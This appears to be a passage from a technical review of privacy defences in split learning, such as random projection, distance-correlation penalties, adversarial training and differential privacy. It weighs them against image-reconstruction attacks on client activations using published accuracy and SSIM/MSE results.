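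for every pair, provided $k$ is at least a constant times $\log n/\varepsilon^2$. The factor $d/k$ corrects for the projection shrinking all distances by about the same proportion. Going from 4,096 numbers to 512 typically puts a squared distance off by about 6%, and going to 128 puts it off by about 12%. Cats therefore stay close to other cats and far from lorries.

But the lemma applies to every pair, including two cats. The projection keeps them distinguishable as well, which is what an attacker needs. LightSplit therefore adds a penalty to the training loss, called within-class compaction:

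$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{WCC}} = \sum_{c} \frac{1}{|S_c|}\sum_{i \in S_c} \lVert \tilde z_i - \mu_c\rVert^2.$$

Here $S_c$ is the set of images of class $c$ in the batch, and $\mu_c$ is the average of what the client sends for them. If two cat images produce (1, 3) and (3, 5), their average is (2, 4) and the penalty is 2. If both produce (2, 4), the penalty is zero and the server cannot tell them apart. The client multiplies the penalty by a chosen weight, $\lambda$, and adds it to the ordinary loss. It computes the penalty using its own labels, so it sends nothing extra.

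The penalty doesn't guarantee that images become harder to tell apart, because the client can also lower it by making all its activations smaller. Activations a tenth as large have a penalty a hundredth as large, and the server can scale them back up.

### What it costs in accuracy

The table gives test accuracy in percent for the fixed lift-back, without the class penalty. All clients shared one client part and held similar data.

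| Dataset | No projection | An eighth of the numbers | A thirty-second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 91.6 | 91.1 | 90.0 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 98.6 | 96.4 | 93.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.2 | 83.5 | 82.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.5 | 52.8 | 51.3 |

On CIFAR-100, the strongest reduction lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, or 13.7% of the original accuracy. The trainable lift-back helped most on this dataset, cutting the accuracy loss from 6.6 points to 3.0 when an eighth of the numbers were sent. According to the paper's abstract, the method retains more than 95% of the accuracy at up to a 32-fold reduction, but in this setting only Fashion-MNIST did so at 32-fold.

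Accuracy fell much more when the client held fewer layers. With about 9,500 weights on the client instead of 83,500, CIFAR-10 accuracy fell by 10.5 points when the client sent an eighth of the numbers and by 16.9 points when it sent a thirty-second. This is a drawback for a method meant for weak devices, which can run only a few layers.

### What the attacks recovered

Cihangiroglu and colleagues tested three passive attacks, SDAR, FORA and UnSplit. For each, the attacker expanded the shorter message back to full size and then ran the attack as usual. The researchers compared the random projection with a learned bottleneck, a small layer that combines the client's grids of activations into fewer grids. This layer is trained on the task loss to choose which combinations to keep, and it preserves the picture's layout.

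These are SDAR's results on CIFAR-10, in the U-shaped form and without the class penalty. Lower SSIM and higher MSE mean better protection.

| Client's blocks | Numbers sent | Random projection: SSIM | Random projection: MSE | Learned bottleneck: SSIM | Learned bottleneck: MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 9 | 8,192 (no defence) | 0.832 | 0.0076 | 0.832 | 0.0076 |
| 4 of 9 | 1,024 | 0.524 | 0.0163 | 0.678 | 0.0185 |
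| 4 of 9 | 256 | 0.347 | 0.0243 | 0.667 | 0.0189 |
| 7 of 9 | 4,096 (no defence) | 0.572 | 0.0232 | 0.572 | 0.0232 |
| 7 of 9 | 512 | 0.360 | 0.0303 | 0.268 | 0.0489 |
| 7 of 9 | 128 | 0.084 | 0.0998 | 0.208 | 0.0486 |

The paper's main comparison uses the shallower cut, where an eightfold reduction lowered the SSIM from 0.83 to 0.52 with the random projection and only to 0.68 with the learned bottleneck. At the deeper cut, where the same reduction takes the client from 4,096 numbers to 512 as in the running example, the learned bottleneck protected the images better on both measures. Once the client sent a sixteenth as many numbers or fewer, the random projection protected them better on both measures at both cuts. At a thirty-second, the reconstruction error with the random projection at the deeper cut was 0.0998, higher than the 0.063 of a blank picture. SDAR must have broken down in that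 run, so the score doesn't show how much of the image the 128 numbers still contained.

A test in which the attacker needs no surrogate gives clearer evidence. The decoder trained directly on the client's own images and activations, which a real server in the U-shaped form could not do. Without a defence, the client sent 16,384 numbers and the decoder reached an SSIM of 0.940. With a learned bottleneck, the client sent 512 numbers and the decoder still reached 0.827. With a random projection, the client sent 2,048 numbers, four times as many as with the bottleneck, but the decoder reached only 0.440. Which combinations of activations the client discards can therefore matter more than how many it discards. A bottleneck trained on the task seems to keep the strongest patterns in the activations, and these patterns also describe the image well.

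The decoder could still recover a good deal of the image after the random projection. With 2,048 numbers, its PSNR was 17.7, a pixel error of about 0.017, or roughly a quarter of the error from a blank picture. With 512 numbers, its PSNR was 16.3, an error of about 0.024. The decoder was designed for undefended activations, so one built for the mixed values might do better.

Cihangiroglu and colleagues report that the learned bottleneck leaked more than no defence under FORA, the attack that matches activations using public images. FORA's LPIPS, where lower means a closer copy, was 0.467 against the undefended client, 0.383 against the learned bottleneck and 0.628 against the random projection. But the undefended run went badly wrong. Its SSIM was −0.42, compared with 0.830 on the same dataset in FORA's own paper, and its pixel error was about three times that of a blank picture. They attribute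 this to a shift in average colour from about 115 to 130, presumably on the usual 0 to 255 scale, but a shift of that size would add only about 0.003 to the error and can't make SSIM negative. SSIM is negative only when the copy tends to get darker where the original gets lighter, as in a photographic negative. In the better-controlled decoder test, the learned bottleneck leaked slightly less than no defence.

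The UnSplit results are weaker evidence still. Against the random projection, UnSplit returned black pictures for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Every MNIST run with the class penalty had an MSE of 0.1656 and an SSIM of 0.1278, whatever the cut or the amount of compression, even when the network had failed to learn and was guessing the digit. Cihangiroglu and colleagues interpret this as a limit on what the projection lets through. A simpler reading is that the attack had stopped responding to the activations, in which case the scores don't measure the defence. At the deeper MNIST cut, the black pictures even had a lower error than UnSplit's reconstructions from the undefended client.

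The class penalty had an erratic effect. At the shallower cut with 1,024 numbers, a weight of 0.01 lowered SDAR's SSIM from 0.524 to 0.374, but a weight of 0.1 left it at 0.527. At the deeper cut, the penalty made SDAR fail more often, again with errors higher than a blank picture would give. Accuracy fell modestly for clients that shared a client part of the larger size. When each client trained its own, a weight of 0.1 removed nearly half of the accuracy on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 accuracy figures also come from ResNet-18, while the SDAR scores come from the smaller network in that attack's own code, so they don't show the protection and the accuracy loss on one model. Only the UnSplit tests measured both on the same network, and their reconstruction scores give little information about the defence.

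### Why a few hundred numbers can be enough

Images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated the number of ways by measuring how far each image is from its nearest neighbours. If images were spread over a flat sheet, doubling the distance searched around an image would take in four times as many others. In ten dimensions it would take in 1,024 times as many, so the rate of growth gives the dimension. Their estimates for CIFAR-10 ranged from 13 to 26, depending on how many neighbours they used. For ImageNet photographs of 150,528 numbers each, the estimates ranged from 26 to 43. As a check, they applied the method to pictures from a generator with only ten free inputs, and the estimates were near ten.

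Estimates of intrinsic dimension are rough. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) tested eight methods on MNIST images of the digit 1 and got results from 8 to 85, although six of the eight fell between 8 and 13. Estimates based on neighbouring images can also miss small details in an image. Still, *Partially Linear Autoencoders for Manifold Learning and Dimensionality Reduction* (2026) cites work that rebuilt MNIST digits accurately from as few as five numbers, and a client that sends 512 numbers sends far more than any of these estimates.

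Compressed sensing is the theory of recovering a signal from fewer measurements than it has unknowns. It works only if the signal has some known structure, and the classical theory assumes that most of its values are zero in a suitable description. Bora, Jalal and colleagues (2017), in *Compressed Sensing using Generative Models*, used an image generator $G$ instead. Given measurements $y = Ax + \eta$ of an image $x$, where $A$ is a random matrix and $\eta$ is noise, they search for the generator input $w$ that minimises $\lVert A\,G(w) - y\rVert^2$. For a generator with $p$ inputs, $\ell$ ReLU layers and $n$ output values, they proved that a number of measurements proportional to $p\,\ell \log n$ is enough to guarantee, with high probability, that the result $\hat w$ satisfies

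$$\lVert G(\hat w) - x\rVert \;\le\; 6\,\min_{w}\lVert G(w) - x\rVert \;+\; 3\lVert\eta\rVert \;+\; 2\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is how far the search falls short of the best match. The first term is the distance from the true image to the nearest one that the generator can draw. The number of measurements grows in proportion to the generator's inputs but only with the logarithm of the number of pixel values.

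They tested this on CelebA face images, each made up of 12,288 numbers, using a generator with 100 inputs. From 500 random measurements, 4% of the original count, the search produced reasonable likenesses. The error was 0.028 per pixel value, on a scale from −1 to 1. When the search had the complete image to match, the error was still 0.020, so most of the error came from the generator's inability to reproduce the faces exactly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook treatment of the theorem, notes that the guarantee depends on how well the prior fits the data. For example, a generator of faces would be little use for recovering images of ships.

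The proof uses only the Johnson–Lindenstrauss property of the random matrix, and LightSplit relies on the same property to keep its accuracy. If the projection preserves the distances between plausible images, two different images produce different messages, and an attacker who can list plausible images can find the right one.

LightSplit projects activations instead of pixels, but the theorem can be applied to activations too. The generator followed by the client part forms a larger network that turns a few inputs into 4,096 activations, and the theorem covers that network. To use it, an attacker would need the client's weights or a good surrogate. The theorem leaves its constant unspecified, so it doesn't establish whether 512 numbers are enough for any particular generator. It also assumes that the matrix is independent of the network, whereas a LightSplit client adapts to the matrix as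 it trains.

Cihangiroglu and colleagues cite the theorem as one reason to test their defence with attacks, but none of those attacks searches inside a generator, the method the theorem describes.

The server also sees each image more than once. The matrix stays the same, but the client part changes, so each pass through the data gives the server 512 somewhat different measurements of the same image. If they differed enough, six passes would give it 3,072 measurements, one for every unknown. The server would have to work out which messages belong to the same image, and late in training the new measurements would mostly repeat the old ones. Even so, this repeated exposure is one reason LightSplit has no formal guarantee. Earlier work proved privacy for random projections, but only for noisy projections that the client releases once.

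### What the projection leaves open

The server can lift the message back because it knows the matrix. In LightSplit-L the server could in principle train without knowing the matrix, but a secret matrix would have the same weakness as Semenov and colleagues' secret rotation, because any client could give it to the server.

Cihangiroglu and colleagues exclude malicious servers from their analysis and leave them to detection methods that check gradients. A hijacking server could make its own encoder produce 512 numbers and train the client to imitate it. The client would then learn to pack as much of the picture as possible into the message, instead of losing an arbitrary part of it.

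They also leave out attacks on labels, which the class penalty probably makes easier. The labels are private in the U-shaped form, but the penalty makes images with the same label produce similar messages, so the server can group them. Reducing the number of dimensions may also help the server. *Similarity-based Label Inference Attack against Training and Inference of Split Learning* applied principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation, to stored activations before clustering them. This improved the label guesses on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and a set of cancer tissue images.

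Even if the penalty works perfectly, the server can still learn what an average member of each class looks like. Cihangiroglu and colleagues accept this as the limit of their method's privacy. It may be harmless when the class is "cat", but in a face-recognition model each class is one person, so the average image shows that person's face.

### Removing chosen features

Other defences choose what to discard by how sensitive or useful it is. DISCO trains a filter that removes the channels (grids of activations) that it rates as sensitive. Qiu and colleagues report that their attack, progressive feature optimization, which searches through a face generator, still works against DISCO. *DRAG* (Lei, Chen and Chen, 2025) used Stable Diffusion as the prior to rebuild images from activations that DISCO had filtered. Its targets included two vision transformers, so the result extends the evidence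 beyond convolutional clients.

Lei and colleagues also tried an adaptive version, in which the attacker ignores the pruned channels when comparing its guess with the client's activations. Those channels would otherwise pull the search towards the wrong image, while the remaining ones can still guide it as before. Their attack assumes that the server has the client's weights, as it would if the client ran a published image model.

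Pruning can also make room for more layers on the client. In *PATROL*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) consider traffic cameras that send activations to a server, which matches the same vehicle across different views while the driver's face should stay private. An attack revealed the driver when the camera ran two of ResNet-18's four blocks, but the driver was hard to identify when it ran all four. They therefore pruned the four blocks to about the size of the original two. Each channel gets a multiplier that training pushes towards zero, and the channels with the smallest multipliers are removed. They also train the client's layers against a reconstruction network and limit how strongly the output of those layers responds to small changes in the image.

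On one vehicle dataset, pruning removed two-thirds of the client's weights and lowered accuracy by 3.1%. The attack's PSNR fell by 11.9% and its SSIM by 10.9%. On another, pruning removed about 92% of the weights and lowered accuracy by 12.7%, while PSNR fell by 21.5% and SSIM by 20.1%. These are small gains in privacy, especially as the attacker in the tests had the training data but not the client's weights.

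*InfoDecom* (Deng, Lu and Duan, 2025) removes information before the image enters the network. The client divides the picture into 8×8 blocks, converts each into 64 frequencies, as JPEG does, and deletes the low ones, which carry the overall brightness and shading that people notice most. The network then classifies the picture from the fine texture that is left. An attacker would have to guess the shading from prior knowledge of what images look like, although edges and outlines survive in the high frequencies.

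A second step trains the client part to produce similar activations for different images while keeping the information the task needs. It resembles LightSplit's class penalty, except that it draws together the activations of images from all classes. Deng and colleagues then add random noise, the only step with a guarantee. The first two steps reduce the noise needed for a given level of privacy, so a client with few layers loses less accuracy.

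## Can the client be trained to hide its input?

A client can also be trained to compute activations that reveal less about its input, rather than projecting or pruning them afterwards. The ordinary training loss does not penalise unneeded detail in the activations, so several defences add a second term that does. The client holds both the images and the activations, so it can compute this term itself and add its gradient to the one the server returns.

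### Penalising distance correlation

Vepakomma, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *NoPeek*, train the network to minimise

$$\alpha_1\,\mathrm{DCOR}(X,Z)+\alpha_2\,\ell(\hat y, y),$$

where $X$ is a batch of images, $Z$ their activations, $\ell$ the usual classification loss, and $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are weights. DCOR is the distance correlation. To compute it, the client measures the distance between every pair of images in the batch and between every pair of activations. It centres each table of distances by subtracting the row and column averages and adding back the overall average. If $A_{ij}$ and $B_{ij}$ are the centred distances, then

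$$\mathrm{DCOR}(X,Z)=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{ij}A_{ij}B_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij}A_{ij}^2\,\sum_{ij}B_{ij}^2}}}.$$

The value is 1 if the distances between activations are proportional to the distances between their images, and close to 0 in a large sample if the activations are unrelated to the images. Unlike mutual information, it has a simple formula and can be estimated without a second network.

The penalty takes time to work, but the server receives activations from the first batch. Vepakomma and colleagues therefore start with a burn-in period, before the client sends any activations, in which it reduces their correlation with the images while preserving their correlation with the labels.

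The method was tested against a decoder trained on pairs of images and activations, which a split-learning server would not normally have. The decoder's reconstructions of UTKFace portraits drifted towards an average face, and most were unidentifiable. In one experiment, the distance correlation fell from 0.6 to 0.22 while accuracy fell much less. The evidence is mostly sample pictures from a single decoder design, and that decoder did poorly on CIFAR-10 even without the defence.

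### What passive attackers still recover

Stronger attacks have since recovered more. *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* reports that FORA, which needs only activations and public images, reconstructed CIFAR-10 images with an SSIM of 0.830 when there was no defence. Training with the heaviest penalty lowered the SSIM to 0.563 and accuracy by 1.5 points. The reconstructions lost their colours but kept their structure.

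Qiu and colleagues tested their attack, which searches through a face generator and uses the client's weights, against three defences. Distance correlation was the most effective. It raised the attack's MSE from 0.003 to 0.052 but lowered the SSIM only from 0.945 to 0.785. They do not report the defended classifier's accuracy.

In the most informative test, the attacker prepared for the defence. Zhu and colleagues added the same penalty to the training of SDAR's surrogate client, so that the surrogate would learn to hide its input as the real client did. They used CIFAR-100 and a ResNet-20 cut after seven blocks, and weighted the penalty by $\alpha$ and the task by $1-\alpha$.

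| $\alpha$ | SDAR's MSE | Training accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0220 | 96.3% |
| 0.1 | 0.0257 | 96.3% |
| 0.2 | 0.0314 | 94.8% |
| 0.4 | 0.0414 | 94.3% |
| 0.8 | 0.0433 | 74.6% |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the defence isn't viable, because the images remain recognisable even at 0.8 and accuracy collapses there. But their table shows a better trade-off at 0.4, where the reconstruction error nearly doubled while accuracy fell by two points. Higher values raised the error very little. A blank picture would have an error of about 0.07, so the attacker still recovered something. They give only training accuracy, though, and accuracy on new images may have fallen by more. They also give no figure for SDAR without the added penalty, so it is unclear how much the preparation helped.

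### When the server is malicious

The client sets the weight of the penalty, but the server controls the size of the gradient it sends back. Pasquini and colleagues exploited this control in their hijacking attack, which replaces the agreed task with one that makes the activations easy to invert. On MNIST, they raised the client's penalty weight from 100 to 10,000. The penalty stopped the attack only at very high weights, where it dominated the other loss so much that the client could not have learned an honest task either. When the server multiplied its own loss by 25, the attack worked even at those weights.

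The client could limit the size of the gradients it accepts, but this would also slow honest training. The penalty also does not stop a hijacking server from inferring one attribute of the input, such as a person's sex.

A server could also avoid the conflict, because the input can still be recoverable when the distance correlation is low. Suppose an image is a single pixel with 256 brightness levels, and the client replaces each level with another from a fixed, randomly shuffled table. Neighbouring levels get unrelated codes, so the distance correlation is low, but anyone with the table can recover every pixel exactly.

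Pasquini and colleagues showed that a neural network can also learn to lower the distance correlation without hiding its input. They trained an encoder and a decoder on CelebA faces to minimise the distance correlation plus 50 times the reconstruction error. The correlation fell as low as it did for an encoder trained only to reduce it, yet the decoder could still rebuild the faces. A hijacking server could steer the client towards such an encoder, and the client's own distance-correlation penalty would then help the attack.

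### Training against a simulated attacker

The alternative is to penalise reconstruction directly. In the method that Li, Rakin and colleagues, in *ResSFL*, call attacker-aware training, the client keeps a decoder $D$ of its own and plays both sides:

$$\min_{f,g}\ \max_{D}\ \ \ell\big(g(f(x)),y\big)+\lambda\,\mathrm{SSIM}\big(D(f(x)),x\big).$$

For each batch, the client first adjusts the decoder to make its reconstructions more like the originals. Then, with the decoder fixed, the client and server update the network to classify well and make those reconstructions worse.

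The decoder needs the original images, so it has to run on the client, and a good one takes a lot of computation. The strongest of the four decoders that Li and colleagues designed takes 76.2 million operations per image, over three times as many as the client's part of their VGG-11 network. The weakest takes 3.6 million but gave little protection because it reconstructed images badly from the start. The penalty was therefore already low and did little to change the client's layers.

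Resistance also builds up slowly during training, as accuracy does, so a client that is safe after 200 passes may already have exposed every image during the first pass.

ResSFL deals with both problems by having an "expert", which may be a powerful client or a third party, do the most demanding training first. The expert trains a client part against the strongest decoder on a different dataset, with a bottleneck that narrows the activations to a few channels. The clients start from these weights and continue training against the weakest decoder, using a low learning rate and updating the decoder only every fifth step. This added 27% to each client's operations, not counting the expert's work.

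Li and colleagues give the server the client's weights in their tests, since it could join as a client, and let it use whichever of the four decoders works best. They set a target MSE of 0.02.

| Expert's data | Clients' data | Accuracy, undefended | Accuracy, ResSFL | Attack's MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 68.5% | 67.5% | 0.050 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN (house numbers) | 96.1% | 96.0% | 0.045 |
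| CIFAR-10 | FaceScrub | 82.2% | 65.2% | 0.021 |
| CIFAR-10 | MNIST | 99.6% | 99.4% | 0.003 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 91.9% | 90.8% | 0.005 |

In the first row, which is the main result, the undefended client had an error of 0.005, while ResSFL's error stayed above the target from the first pass to the last. But the resistance did not carry over to MNIST, or from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, even when the clients froze the expert's weights. Li and colleagues suggest that it transfers only from a harder task to an easier one, and that CIFAR-10 is harder to protect than CIFAR-100. On faces, ResSFL barely met the target and reduced accuracy by 17 points.

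Even in the headline result, the attack could still recover much of the picture. The reconstructions had an SSIM of 0.547, far above the 0.3 below which He and colleagues count an image as unrecognisable. Their error of 0.050 was most of the way to that of a blank picture, so the attack may have got the outlines roughly right but the colours and brightness wrong.

### The choice of attacker

A defence can look much better against a weak attacker. Li and colleagues tested distance correlation at its heaviest setting on CIFAR-100. The MSE was 0.051 with their weakest decoder, well above the target, and 0.019 with their strongest, just below it.

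ResSFL also gave imperfect protection against other people's decoders. Xia, Yu and colleagues, whose own defence comes next, tested it on CIFAR-10 with a bigger decoder that had access to the whole training set and the client's weights. The reconstruction error was 0.0240 on new images but 0.0146 on the training images, which are the ones a split-learning client wants to protect. However, the decoder had trained on those same images, which made them easier to reconstruct.

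A defence can look stronger than it is if it is tested only with attacks that weren't designed to get around it. This has happened in the related field of model inversion, where attackers try to reconstruct images of the people a trained classifier recognises, without access to activations. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) retested nine defences with attacks adapted to get around them. Against one defence on FaceScrub, the share of reconstructions matched to the right person rose from 10.5% to 69.2%, and against another it rose from 40.1% to 87.3%. Defences at the cut have had far fewer tests of this kind.

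### Maximising the attacker's uncertainty

A simulated attacker measures only what that attacker can do. *How Breakable Is Privacy* (2025) describes a shift towards objectives from information theory, which try to limit what any attacker could recover. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Insights in Model Inversion Robustness and Conditional Entropy Maximization*, prove that the average error $\xi$ of the best possible reconstruction satisfies

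$$\xi \;\ge\; \frac{1}{2\pi e}\exp\!\left(\frac{2H(X\mid Z)}{d}\right),$$

where $d$ is the number of pixel values and $H(X\mid Z)$ is the uncertainty about the image that remains once the attacker has the activations. The proof uses the fact that, for a given variance, the normal distribution has the most entropy. A lot of remaining uncertainty therefore requires a lot of remaining variance, and the best guess cannot have a smaller squared error than that variance. If all the attacker can tell about a pixel is that it lies somewhere in a range 0.2 wide, the bound is 0.0023 and the true error of the best guess is 0.0033.

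Without noise, a one-to-one client leaves no uncertainty and the bound is zero. Xia and colleagues therefore add normally distributed noise to the activations. They assume that the activations form clusters, each with a normal distribution, and minimise

$$\sum_i \pi_i\left(-\log \pi_i+\tfrac12\log\frac{|\Sigma_i+\Sigma_p|}{|\Sigma_p|}\right).$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the share of images in cluster $i$, $\Sigma_i$ the covariance of that cluster and $\Sigma_p$ the covariance of the noise. The vertical bars denote the determinant, a measure of how much space a cluster takes up. With a single activation and the paper's noise level of 0.025, a cluster with a standard deviation of 0.1 contributes 1.42 from the second term, and a cluster with a standard deviation of 0.05 contributes 0.80. The loss thus draws the images in a cluster together until the noise hides the differences between them. It resembles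 LightSplit's class penalty, but shrinking all the activations now helps hide the images, because the noise stays the same size and a server that scales the activations back up also scales up the noise.

They added this term to seven existing defences. Averaged over two attacks, the gains in reconstruction error they highlight ranged from 12.9% on new CIFAR-10 images to 48.2% on FaceScrub training images, and average accuracy hardly changed. These are percentage increases on small errors. The best combination on CIFAR-10, which also trained against a simulated attacker, had an SSIM of 0.484 and an error of 0.0355 on new images, about 25 times the undefended error but only a little over half that of a blank picture. Its accuracy was 87.6%, against 91.9% with no defence.

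The theorem indicates whether one version of a client hides more than another, but it does not certify any particular error for these models. Nobody can compute the entropy of all natural images, so Xia and colleagues replace it with a convenient constant. The second formula also depends on the clusters having normal distributions. Because the bound applies to the average over all images, an unusual image could leak much more than the rest.

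Xia and colleagues study split inference, with one party training the whole network before anyone uses it. Their tests therefore don't show how well the method would work in split learning, where the server receives the client's activations while the client part is still learning to hide the input. They report no extra computation, but training involves fitting the clusters to the activations of the entire dataset on every pass.

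### How model-agnostic are these defences?

Distance correlation comes closest to working with any model, since it needs only a batch of inputs and their activations. ResSFL scores reconstructions by SSIM, so in its published form it works only for images. The entropy method ties its clusters to classes, three per class in the tests, so a model that predicts a continuous value would need a different rule. Gu and colleagues apply a related idea to language models. They insert a small network at the cut that turns the client's activations into a mean and a spread, then sends a random draw from that distribution. Training penalizes the information about the text that gets through.

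The weight of the added loss term is hard to choose. Vepakomma and colleagues note that the right weight depends on the position of the cut and the type of layer, because a dense layer can reach a low distance correlation more easily than a convolution. Li and colleagues retuned both the penalty and the bottleneck for each of nine combinations of network and cut. Their defence lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 0.6 points with a MobileNet-V2 cut after four layers, but by 16 points with a VGG-11 cut after the first layer, so the drop is largest for weak devices that can run only one or two layers. Xia and colleagues used a single default setting on four datasets and two networks, which suggests that their term needs less tuning.

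Training the client to hide its input also requires the ability to retrain the model. Split learning clients are already training, but a device that only runs the first layers of a finished model can't use this defense. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Split Learning* (Higgins, Razavi-Far and colleagues, 2025) raises this objection to adversarial training and proposes an add-on that leaves the original network unchanged. The method finds the parts of an image that reveal a sensitive attribute, blurs them, and trains a small autoencoder on the resulting activations. In some settings, the server's accuracy fell by about 4% and the attacker's by more than 20%.

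## Which protections hold whatever the model?

Researchers have tested LightSplit and most methods that train a client to hide its input only against particular attacks, and a better attack can undo such a defence. In *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*, Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020) broke InstaHide, which disguised training images by blending each private image with others and flipping the signs of random pixels. InstaHide's designers had issued a challenge of 5,000 disguised images made from 100 private ones. Carlini and colleagues took absolute values, which removed the effect of the sign flips, and trained a network to recognise disguised images that shared a source. They then solved a set of linear equations and recovered near-identical copies of all 100 private images. The attack relied on having many disguised versions of each image, and a split-learning server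 also gets a new version of each image's activations on every pass.

A proven guarantee also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, though only for the kind of leak it describes.

### What a useful message cannot hide

Carlini and colleagues also proved a limit on every scheme in which a client encodes its examples one by one and shares the encodings, as it does at the cut. They defined privacy as indistinguishability. An attacker picks two images with the same label, receives the encoding of one and guesses which it was. The scheme is private if the attacker can do little better than chance.

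Suppose the encodings are good enough to train classifiers for many unrelated yes-or-no questions, such as whether a picture was taken outdoors. Let $e$ be the share of answers those classifiers get wrong on encoded images. Let $\gamma$ be a share of the questions such that 99% of images differ from any given list of answers on at least that share. The attacker can then tell the two images apart with an advantage of at least

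$$0.99 - \frac{e}{\gamma},$$

where 0 means guessing and 1 means always being right.

To tell which of two images an encoding came from, the attacker runs it through the classifiers and compares their answers with the true answers for the first image. If the encoding came from the first image, the average mismatch is $e$, so the mismatch is $\gamma$ or more in at most a fraction $e/\gamma$ of cases. If it came from the other image, the mismatch is at least $\gamma$ 99% of the time. With $e = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 0.4$, the attacker's advantage is at least 0.865.

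A split network usually has only one task, so its client could in principle discard any information that task doesn't need. Another theorem in the paper shows that, in this case, either an attacker can distinguish images of the same class or an almost perfect classifier can be extracted from the scheme. For example, a client that sends only the correct label hides everything else about the image, but it has already done the classification itself. At the usual early cuts, the many-questions theorem is probably the better guide, because early layers keep features that are useful for many tasks.

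Carlini and colleagues point out that these theorems do not rule out protection against reconstruction. For example, a message might reveal which of two photographs the client sent without revealing the faces in the photograph.

### Differential privacy at the cut

Differential privacy is a form of indistinguishability. In its local version the client adds the noise itself, so it does not have to trust the server. If $M(x)$ is the noisy message for input $x$, then for any two inputs $x$ and $x'$ and any set $S$ of possible messages,

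$$\Pr[M(x)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(x')\in S] + \delta.$$

Here $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for the guarantee to fail. With $\varepsilon = 1$, and ignoring $\delta$, the message can change the server's odds between any two images by a factor of at most $e \approx 2.7$.

To meet this condition, the client first limits how far apart two messages can be. Suppose it shrinks any list of 4,096 activations that is longer than 64, measured as the square root of the sum of squares. A typical activation is then about 1 in size, and two lists differ by at most 128. The standard formula for normally distributed noise gives a standard deviation of

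$$\sigma = \frac{128\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon},$$

which is about 620 for $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.00001$. The noise on each number is therefore hundreds of times larger than the number itself. A client that sends only 16 numbers of typical size 1 needs a standard deviation of about 39, so a narrow cut makes this protection cheaper.

The server cannot avoid the loss of accuracy, whatever method it uses. If ten classes are equally common and the server knows only the message, its accuracy is at most $1/(1+9e^{-\varepsilon})$, ignoring $\delta$. That is 23% for $\varepsilon = 1$. Reaching 94% requires $\varepsilon$ of about 5, at which the message can change the odds between two images by a factor of 148. This is why Hwang, Li and Maeng (2026), in *Spectrum-Aware Bounds on Invertibility for Privacy-Enhancing Instance Encoding*, consider any meaningfully strong differential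 privacy incompatible with useful encodings.

### Why training rounds add up

Once the client's layers have nearly stopped changing, the server can average the noisy messages it receives for an image over 100 passes, which makes the noise ten times smaller. To keep the same guarantee over 100 passes, the client has to add ten times as much noise to each message, or about 6,200 in the example. A client with frozen layers can avoid this by computing one noisy message per image and letting the server reuse it.

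*Secure Split Learning against Property Inference, Data Reconstruction, and Feature Space Hijacking* has the client keep the $K$ largest activations, cap each at $C$, set some to zero at random and add Laplace noise. The privacy budget $\varepsilon$ is split equally between the random zeroing and the noise, which gives the noise a scale of $4KC/\varepsilon$. Keeping half of 4,096 activations with a cap of 10 would give a scale of 81,920 at $\varepsilon = 1$.

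Its privacy loss over $T$ training steps is

$$\gamma\varepsilon\sqrt{2T\ln(1/\delta)} + \gamma\varepsilon T\,(e^{\gamma\varepsilon}-1),$$

where $\gamma$ is now the share of the data in each batch. For 50,000 records, batches of 32, 100 passes and $\varepsilon = 1$ per message, the total is about 1.3. Simply adding up the 100 messages per record gives 100.

The small total $\varepsilon$ depends on the server not knowing which records are in each batch. But in the paper's setting, two companies hold different features of the same customers and have to match up their rows, so the server does know. The reported accuracies may therefore come with a weaker privacy guarantee than the stated $\varepsilon$. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 65.3% at $\varepsilon = 1$ and 74.4% at $\varepsilon = 4$, against 76.2% without protection. The server in this study also holds part of each record, so these accuracies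 are higher than a server could reach from the message alone.

### A floor on the reconstruction error

A weaker promise is that nobody can reconstruct the input accurately, even if the server can tell which of two inputs it received. Maeng and colleagues based such a promise on Fisher information, which measures how sharply the distribution of the noisy message changes when the input changes. If $J$ holds the slopes of the activations with respect to the $d$ pixels, and the client adds normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the Fisher information is $J^\top J/\sigma^2$. The attacker's mean squared error is then at least

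$$\frac{d}{\mathrm{Tr}(J^\top J)/\sigma^2},$$

where $\mathrm{Tr}$ adds up the diagonal entries.

If an image has two pixels and the client sends their sum and their difference, each with noise of standard deviation 0.1, both diagonal entries of $J^\top J$ are 2. The floor on the mean squared error per pixel is then $2/(4/0.01) = 0.005$. Solving the two equations for the pixels gives exactly this error on average.

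The formula assumes an unbiased attacker, whose guesses for each image would average out to the true image over many draws of the noise. Attackers who use a prior are biased, so their error can fall below the floor. In the example, noise of 1 gives a floor of 0.5 on the squared error, but if the pixels lie between 0 and 1, an attacker who ignores the message and guesses 0.5 for every pixel has a squared error of at most 0.25.

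Maeng, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Bounding the Invertibility of Privacy-preserving Instance Encoding using Fisher Information*, removed this assumption by adding a term for the prior:

$$\mathrm{MSE} \ge \frac{1}{\mathrm{Tr}(J^\top J)/(d\sigma^2) + \mathrm{Tr}(S)/d}.$$

The first term is an average over images. $S$ is large when the attacker can narrow down the input before seeing any message. If the two pixels are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.25, about that of CIFAR-10 pixels, the second term is 16. Noise of 1 now gives a floor of 0.056, just under the 0.063 that an attacker gets by always guessing the average.

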